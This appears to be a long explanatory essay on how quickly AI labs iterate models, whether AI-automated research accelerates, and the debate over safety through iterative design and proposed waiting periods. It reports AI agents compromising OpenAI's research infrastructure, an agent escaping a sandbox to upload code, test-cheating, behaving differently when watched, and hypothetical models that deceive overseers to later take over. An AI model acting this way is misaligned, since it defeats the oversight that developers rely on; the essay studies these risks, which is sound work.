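OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the 13 months between them, it also released at least GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore released a new model about every nine weeks, while a single pretraining run usually takes longer than that.

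Instead of pretraining a new network for every release, a developer can take an existing base model and repeat only the much shorter post-training, as OpenAI did for its updates to GPT-4o. A version number doesn't reliably show which kind of training a release had. Epoch AI's long-term trend excludes models fine-tuned from an existing base, so its figures mostly describe full training runs.

Developers can also overlap their runs. A company that starts a 100-day run every 50 days will finish a model every 50 days. But suppose someone discovers a flaw in the training data the day after a run begins. Unless the company abandons that run, it can first fix the flaw in the next one, which starts 49 days later and takes another 100. Two more models with the flaw will come out in the meantime. A company can therefore release models often and still get slow feedback, which is why the goblins survived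 into GPT-5.5.

The final training run also accounts for a small part of R&D computing spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of this went on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. These are shares of money rather than time, but they suggest how much trial and error comes before a final run starts.

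### The slowest step sets the pace

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days and tests it for 14, about as long as METR's slower evaluations take. Making the tests ten times faster would shorten the cycle from 114 days to 101.4, or by 11%. The same improvement would cut a larger percentage of the cycle if training were shorter.

| Training | Testing | Testing's share of the cycle | Time saved by tests ten times faster |
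|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| 30 days | 14 days | 32% | 29% |
| 10 days | 14 days | 58% | 53% |

Under Amdahl's law, making a step *k* times faster saves *s*(1 − 1/*k*) of the total time, where *s* is the share that step takes up. Even instant tests can therefore save no more than testing's share of the total. Most of an evaluation is human work, so at a company with a 10-day training run, people rather than chips would limit how fast it could develop new systems.

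Security work can also delay the cycle. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in September, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI used the time to tighten its training environments and extend its monitoring. On 7 August it further restricted work on its Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on these models fell by another 59%. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed. Delaying one model may therefore slow research much less than it slows that model.

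### A model of AI research done by AI

If AI systems did all the work of AI research, better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI. If this loop is strong enough, software improves faster and faster even on a fixed number of chips, which Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Some people object that each new generation would still need months of training. Davidson answers this objection in what he describes as a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025).

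Davidson starts from a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that economists use for technologies that get harder to improve as they advance. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of computation, and let *R* be the research effort. In its simplest form,

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R* / *S*^(1/*r*)

Here *c* is a constant, and *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, so that

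growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, because in that case the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers improve. When *r* is above 1, the pace doubles each time software has doubled *N* times, where *N* = 1/(1 − 1/*r*). Davidson's rough estimate of *N* is 5, which corresponds to *r* = 1.25, but he thinks *N* could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

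To account for training time, Davidson splits each generation into improving the software and retraining the AI. The whole cycle runs twice as fast only if both steps do. Five doublings of software make the research twice as fast. A sixth lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time. The pace therefore doubles every six doublings of software instead of every five, a delay of about 20%. The delay is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number to two.

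Davidson also built spreadsheets that follow the process day by day, and these gave much longer delays. They begin just after a company has spent 100 days training the first AI that can do all the research. The company then uses half of its chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. Software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the months until software efficiency becomes infinite. This is possible in the equations because each doubling takes less time than the one before, but in reality progress would reach some other limit first.

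| *N* | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Progress takes about three times as long with a 100-day first run and about twice as long with a 30-day one. The 20% figure is much smaller because it assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so training would already be short by the time software was improving ten times as fast as in 2025. In the spreadsheets, by contrast, research suddenly becomes ten times faster while training still takes 100 days. At first the extra training adds little to what the AI already has, and after 60 days the effective total has risen by only 60%.

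### Whether runs can keep getting shorter

Both versions depend on training getting faster, and until 2025 the largest runs were getting longer. Developers had good reason to lengthen them while algorithmic efficiency was only tripling each year, so this trend doesn't refute Davidson. If efficiency doubled every month, as it does at the start of the spreadsheets, Epoch AI's formula would put the best length at about six weeks instead of 8.6 months. Developers would then want to shorten their runs, though not to 30 days.

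Davidson assumes that companies can spread training over enough chips at once to keep it short, but this is uncertain. If they cannot, Davidson warns, retraining could slow progress much more. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a likely obstacle. If each attempt takes an agent eight hours and training needs 100 rounds of attempts one after another, training lasts at least 33 days, however many copies are running. Developers can shorten this by starting new attempts before the old ones have finished.

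Davidson's cycle also has no step for testing. If a company tests every generation for 14 days before training the next, it can produce at most 26 generations a year, even if research and training took no time. It could test one generation while training the next, but then it would start each run without knowing what was wrong with the last model.

Some improvements need no new pretraining. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can take effect immediately, and fine-tuning takes days. Davidson left most of these out of the retraining analysis but acknowledges that they might allow very fast progress without training from scratch.

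### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

By late 2026 there was some evidence of how much AI had already sped up AI research. METR finished a study of Anthropic in October and concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, and they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use.

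The published evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

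The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Their scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Someone who saw only the released models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). But part of the doubling may come from how the scale is built, as with any such index, and AECI covers little open-ended work.

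An index can show that progress sped up, but not why. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. One of those causes may be the shift to reasoning models, which Epoch AI identified in April 2026 as the driver of the acceleration it found on three of four measures.

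Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check that figure. The doubling has better public support, but the 1.4 figure from all developers' models is a good reason not to treat it as precise.

### How much work AI does at OpenAI

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. Until June, total agent time had been lower than total human time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending has recently been doubling roughly every month.

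These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, so an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a right one. The number of experiments per researcher is more relevant to feedback speed. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

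In November, OpenAI reported that agents working by themselves completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. An agent can monitor a training run overnight so that a researcher doesn't have to, but this doesn't shorten the run.

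Success rates show which jobs AI can take over, but it is hard to work out the pace of progress from them. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents and choose harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents became much more useful. Successful tasks may also have needed human help. In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

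The amount of code written is another imperfect measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption, because agents can write a lot of code that nobody needs, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

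### Whether computing power will limit the gain

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making researchers ten times faster doesn't make research ten times faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this reasoning to work backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must have sped up the staff.

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training computation. If only the software improved faster, and it accounted for half to two thirds of progress before, it must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
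2. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so researchers need a still larger gain to keep up the new pace. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. That is weak support, given that the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The square root is also an assumption. Economists ask how well one input can replace another and call the answer the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on labour *L* and experimental computing *K*, a standard equation for the pace of progress is

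pace = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Cotra's square root corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At lower values, extra labour runs into a ceiling unless computing grows too. The table keeps *K* fixed and gives the resulting speed-up.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
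| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Some economists hold that the slower-growing input determines the pace, as at the bottom of the table. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strongest versions of this view. The table supports this argument if the speed-up is real. But at 10 times the labour, the top three rows differ by less than METR's uncertainty, even though their ceilings range from 4 to no ceiling. Progress so far therefore gives little indication of when computing might become the limit, and Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible.

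The speed-up may not have come from labour alone, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

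software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If computing grows in proportion to labour, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. Davidson's argument assumes that growth in computing has not accelerated. Epoch AI's public estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year can't settle whether this is true, because that spending includes the cost of serving customers.

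Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra computing if AI had not made its researchers more productive. But the disagreement also matters in practice, because if Tadepalli is right, a limit on computing for research would slow progress considerably, even if AI agents kept improving.

### New methods that need larger models or new data

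Some algorithms work well only in models trained with more computation and data. If many of the best discoveries are like this, researchers with a fixed number of chips will run out of good algorithms to find. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would happen if progress in algorithms were half as fast without growth in training computation. That would halve *r*, the constant in Davidson's growth model. *r* would fall from 1.25 to about 0.63, and progress would slow down. Even in the optimistic case with *N* = 2, *r* would fall from 2 to 1, and progress would only continue at a steady pace.

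Data shortages seem less serious for the feedback loop. Today's models learned current research methods from millions of human explanations and programs, but no such collection exists for a method that an AI invented last month. Developers also improve training data largely by collecting the work of human experts, which won't help much once models are better than the experts. AI would then have to write its own examples, which would take a lot of computing.

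Forethought argues that these problems would delay progress without stopping it from accelerating. For example, if generations that would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so each is still faster than the last. This holds only if the percentage slowdown stays about the same. If good data became harder to produce with every generation, the extra delay could cancel the acceleration. Forethought also thinks a data shortage could plausibly delay the point at which AI can do all the research, because there are far fewer records of good research judgement than of good code.

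METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. After reading the public report, Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The evidence greatly raised his estimate of how much research labour a better model supplies, but had much less effect on his estimate of what that labour can achieve without more computing power. He is still unsure whether progress would keep accelerating, but even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

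## The dispute over whether fast iteration makes AI safe

If AI research keeps speeding up, developers will go through more generations of models each year, giving them more chances to find and correct faults but less time to study each generation before using it to help build the next. Researchers have argued for years about whether trial and error can make AI safe under these conditions, and in 2026 some began proposing ways to deliberately slow the cycle.

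### Inspecting a model and trying again

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far more control over an AI model than anyone has over a person. Developers can read and change every weight, test many identical copies, and return a model to its earlier state after an experiment. Belrose and Pope expected each controllable generation to help control the next, and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

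A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog relies on these advantages. If testers see signs that a model is misaligned (has aims its developers did not intend), they look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or change the plan if attempts keep failing in the same way. Monitoring continues once the model is in use.

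The results of such a plan depend heavily on the tests. Suppose half of all attempts produce a well-aligned model, and the tests pass all of these but catch 90% of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 50 well-aligned models and 5 misaligned ones pass, so about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, 10 well-aligned models and 9 misaligned ones pass, and the developer is almost as likely to release a misaligned model as a well-aligned one. Making more attempts raises the chance that some model will pass, but not the chance that a model that passes is well-aligned.

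### Problems that training hides

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that people in most fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this works for AI too, so people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

In one of these cases, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they write code that fails without reporting an error. The dashboard looks better, but customers have the same trouble as before, and over time more faults go unnoticed. Wentworth makes the same objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours highly rated ones. Training removes the faults that raters notice and can reward those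 they consistently overlook, even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful.

Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had much the same effect, but Google could see this because it also measured signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions and did not use that measure in training. Developers can partly protect themselves by keeping some tests out of training. But if a team tries twenty training methods and keeps the one whose model does best on a reserved test, it has selected for passing that test too.

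Wentworth also considers the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time and the world has survived. He replies that the truth often comes out only after a disaster, and that it was hard for any disaster to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. This explains why past survival is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that developers will fail to find hidden problems in AI models, which they can examine far more closely than an executive can examine a workforce.

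### Not knowing what to look for

Developers can also miss a problem that nobody has hidden. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The design works, and the user publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered that question correctly.

Wentworth doubts that having AI models suggest the questions is enough. In his example, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another promises that the procedure lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, and testing the powder means setting off an explosive at home. Similarly, if developers can't tell which of two AI models is right about a danger, they can't use the warning without already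 trusting one of them.

Public use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery, but it works less well for harm that appears slowly. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's health. Finding the damage in a laboratory would have taken a large test lasting decades. Running a thousand copies of an AI model would not reveal this kind of harm any sooner, because the harm takes time to appear in the people affected.

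Some goals are hard to measure even with unlimited time. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping him work out whether he should. A campaign can try many messages and count the votes each one wins, but it has no similar way to measure whether Bob has chosen well. Trial and error therefore improves persuasion but may not improve his judgement.

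### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". He means the first time developers run a system so capable that, if misaligned, it would kill everyone, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

The usual reply is that developers can still learn from earlier attempts. Engineers get one attempt to land each Mars rover, but they test its parachute, radar and engines beforehand. Nowhere on Earth has both the gravity and the thin air of Mars, so they have to calculate how the separate tests combine. They can do this because they understand the physics of falling objects well, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a model's aims change as it becomes more capable.

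Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) asks whether such a moment has to come at all. Carlsmith links it to the point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four ways this could happen:

- A single AI system could do it alone.
- A group of systems could do it by coordinating.
- Many systems could do it without coordinating, by seeking power within a short period.
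- Many systems could do it in the same uncoordinated way over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single system will ever get this much power, and that this outcome is worth working towards. The other cases are harder to avoid if companies use superhuman agents throughout the economy. Copying makes them even harder to avoid, because instances of one model share the same tendencies and may all seek power in the same circumstances without communicating.

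### Whether very careful developers could succeed

In October 2025, the researcher and novelist Max Harms published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a long reply to Wentworth's essay. Harms also thinks that developers who try to reach safe superintelligence by iteration will probably fail, and he calls the attempt reckless, but he and Wentworth disagree about whether failure is certain.

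The reply describes a hypothetical AI called Yunna, about as capable as a thousand brilliant people working together. Yunna is already more or less corrigible in familiar situations, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown. It reasons in readable language, specialists examine its network, and its developers set traps to catch misbehaviour. The developers then try to improve it gradually until it is corrigible in every situation.

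Harms groups Wentworth's objections into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project: a sudden jump in ability (25%), deception or hidden problems (50%), and confusion about what corrigibility means (70%). If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms presents this 11% as thinking aloud, and it assumes that the three dangers are independent. With the same guesses, the chance of success could be as high as 30% if the dangers tend to affect the same projects, or as low as zero if they tend to affect different ones. The calculation therefore shows what Harms believes but can't settle the disagreement with Wentworth.

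In the comments, someone who appears to be Wentworth objects that training acts only on what Yunna writes. It can reward Yunna for seeming to search its own mind for bad intentions, but not for really doing so. Harms compares training Yunna to teaching algebra. A teacher who rewards right answers can't see into a pupil's mind, but can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles. After enough of this, the teacher can reasonably conclude that the pupil knows algebra.

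Harms acknowledges that a pupil's motives are harder to test than a pupil's knowledge, but behaviour gives some evidence of motives too. Someone who suspects that beavers build dams to silence running water can play the sound through a loudspeaker and see whether a beaver covers the speaker. Harms then notes that a beaver doesn't know it is in an experiment. Models often do know, and some behave differently when they do.

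Wentworth seems to reply that people who rely on this kind of indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring, so they would do better to ignore it. The blackmail experiments partly support both sides. The natural reading of the transcripts, that the models acted to preserve themselves, was wrong, but researchers discovered the mistake by running another experiment.

### What one generation can show about the next

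Most of these disagreements are about whether a safe result in one generation is evidence about the next, more capable one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) assumes that it is. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, and had treated its early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. By 2025 it expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. For this reason, it follows a policy of iterative deployment, releasing successive models and learning from their use.

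Wentworth's two best-known exceptions are a sudden jump in ability and a model that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. In either case, lessons from one generation would no longer carry over to the next. Harms thinks cautious developers could probably notice a jump and shut the system down. Deception is harder to rule out, because a model that intends to act against its developers only when it can win has good reason to behave well until then.

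Probability theory shows what is at stake. Suppose a company's models are either trustworthy or waiting for a chance to take over, and that all generations are of the same kind. A trustworthy model never shows signs of wanting to take over, while a waiting one gives itself away with probability *s* in each generation. After *n* generations without a sign, the odds that the models are trustworthy have risen by a factor of

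1 / (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If *s* is one half, five such generations multiply the odds by 32, but if *s* is one tenth, they multiply the odds by only 1.7. If waiting models never give themselves away, the company learns nothing from any number of such generations. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the next model, because they assume different values of *s*. The formula also assumes that *s* stays constant, but a more capable model may be better at hiding its aims.

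Current models often misbehave where their developers can see it, which suggests that *s* has been well above zero for many kinds of bad behaviour. But a model loses little if it is caught cheating on a programming test, so careless cheating there is weaker evidence that a later model would also be careless with a plan that depended on secrecy.

A safeguard can seem sound until a more persistent model arrives, as happened in one case at OpenAI. An agent was supposed to submit code to the code-sharing website GitHub, but its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up after failing to find a way round the restrictions. The new one searched for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and uploaded the code. Tests on the earlier models had therefore measured how soon they gave up as well as how secure the sandbox was.

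An optimist can point out that the damage was small and that OpenAI now knows about the problem. OpenAI also concludes that monitors have to follow the whole course of a model's work, because many safeguards approve or block single actions, and a model that works for days can reach a harmful result through steps that each look acceptable. But OpenAI could learn this with little damage only because the model's first serious attempt to get out of the sandbox had a harmless purpose.

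### A fixed wait before internal use

Even people who expect to learn from each generation need time to do so, and AI companies often use a new model for research before the public sees it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum for this time. The proposal, which dates from 11 November, would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly takes checkpoints for testing.
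2. It computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and files it with an auditor. If anyone later changes the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches.
3. For a fixed number of days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
4. After that, the developer may use it widely inside the company.

The developer may keep training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this but saw two drawbacks. Developers would take fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped their work. They would also keep inventing better training methods during the delay and could apply them all at once when it ended, which would cause a larger jump in ability.

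The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer could not easily avoid the rule by improving a model in many small steps, because the steps would add up. Models below a set level of ability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

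The starting period of ten calendar days contains at most eight working days, so it is shorter than METR's slower evaluations and much shorter than the 20 business days in the European Union's Code of Practice. annawang expects that the period will need to be longer as models work in large groups, keep memories and take on longer tasks, because the resulting problems take longer to appear. A waiting period of any length also doesn't guarantee good tests, since a developer could file a hash, run a few familiar benchmarks and let the remaining days pass.

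### Research with older models

In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested a much longer delay. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Under this rule, Anthropic's researchers in early December 2026 would have had to work with models trained by early March. These include Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Claude Mythos, but no later models.

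Lifland and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. It would slow the feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI, and it would delay the point at which the models doing the research could sabotage it or give their successors aims that the models choose themselves. A testing period helps with the second danger only if the tests detect such a model, whereas an older model may be unable to do the damage.

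As an alternative, the group has proposed limiting the computing power used to improve AI abilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of companies' chips used for this work and have auditors check how the chips are used. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone an intelligence explosion by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such caps equal to delays or slightly better, and ideally would combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect in the long run.

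### Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic became the first test of the idea. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing AI development enough to do it safely. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors, and would let a government agency extend it.

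Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure investors and competitors put on AI companies, though Amodei has said the period may grow. The commitment is also narrower than annawang's proposal, which would block every internal use except safety testing. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes Anthropic's commitment as an experiment that applies to models that advance the frontier and restricts only their use in research on future models' abilities.

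*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
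|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse. The delays can still be longer than the waiting period, because the same wait leaves researchers further behind the newest software as progress speeds up. Software that is 60 days old is about 11% less efficient than the newest if the efficiency of AI software doubles once a year, but only a quarter as efficient if it doubles every month, as at the start of Davidson's spreadsheets.

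Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei has written that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter.

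A wait also gives testers time to examine a model before it can influence its successors, a benefit these figures don't measure. A fourteen-day wait that barely slows progress could still be valuable if testers found a serious fault on the tenth day. Fourteen days is long enough for METR's usual evaluation, but much shorter than the four months Apollo planned to spend at OpenAI.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports that the main aims were to protect the company's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

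### The gap between internal and public models

Most safety testing has concentrated on the weeks before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this suits products such as cars, which mainly endanger their users, but that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research to pursue its own aims. METR therefore recommended that companies forecast dangerous abilities before training and test for them at least before widespread internal use.

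Delaying the use of a trained model does not protect it from theft. METR points out that a company can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. A 90-day wait therefore does not make a model less attractive to thieves. Only better security or a delay in the training itself addresses this risk.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from July 2026, goes further and argues that delaying only the public release may do harm. If earlier models inside the company did the research behind an AI system that could take over the world, they could have shaped its aims long before the release. A government or company that holds back the finished system for testing may then be too late, since the system might pass by pretending to be safe. The delay also leaves the public, outside researchers and most officials with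 an outdated idea of what AI can do, and gives the few people inside the company more power.

The post's main example is Claude Mythos. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The post tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. During those months, Anthropic's researchers could use the model, but outsiders could study it only through limited programmes for selected partners.

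The post also gives reasons for delay. Holding back a model probably reduces the short-term risk that someone will use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and gives defenders time to prepare. Public release lets competitors use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers, which speeds up the race. The author thinks this may be the greatest harm from release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. The author therefore recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

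In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton estimates that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the AECI scale from late February to late September 2026. The rule would prevent companies from using such a lead in their research, but it would also give them a reason to release a new model before testing was complete, so that their researchers could use it.

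Anthropic's latest policy may widen the gap again. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Under the 14-day rule, its researchers could use such a model to improve the next one after two weeks, while the public waits for the pause to end.
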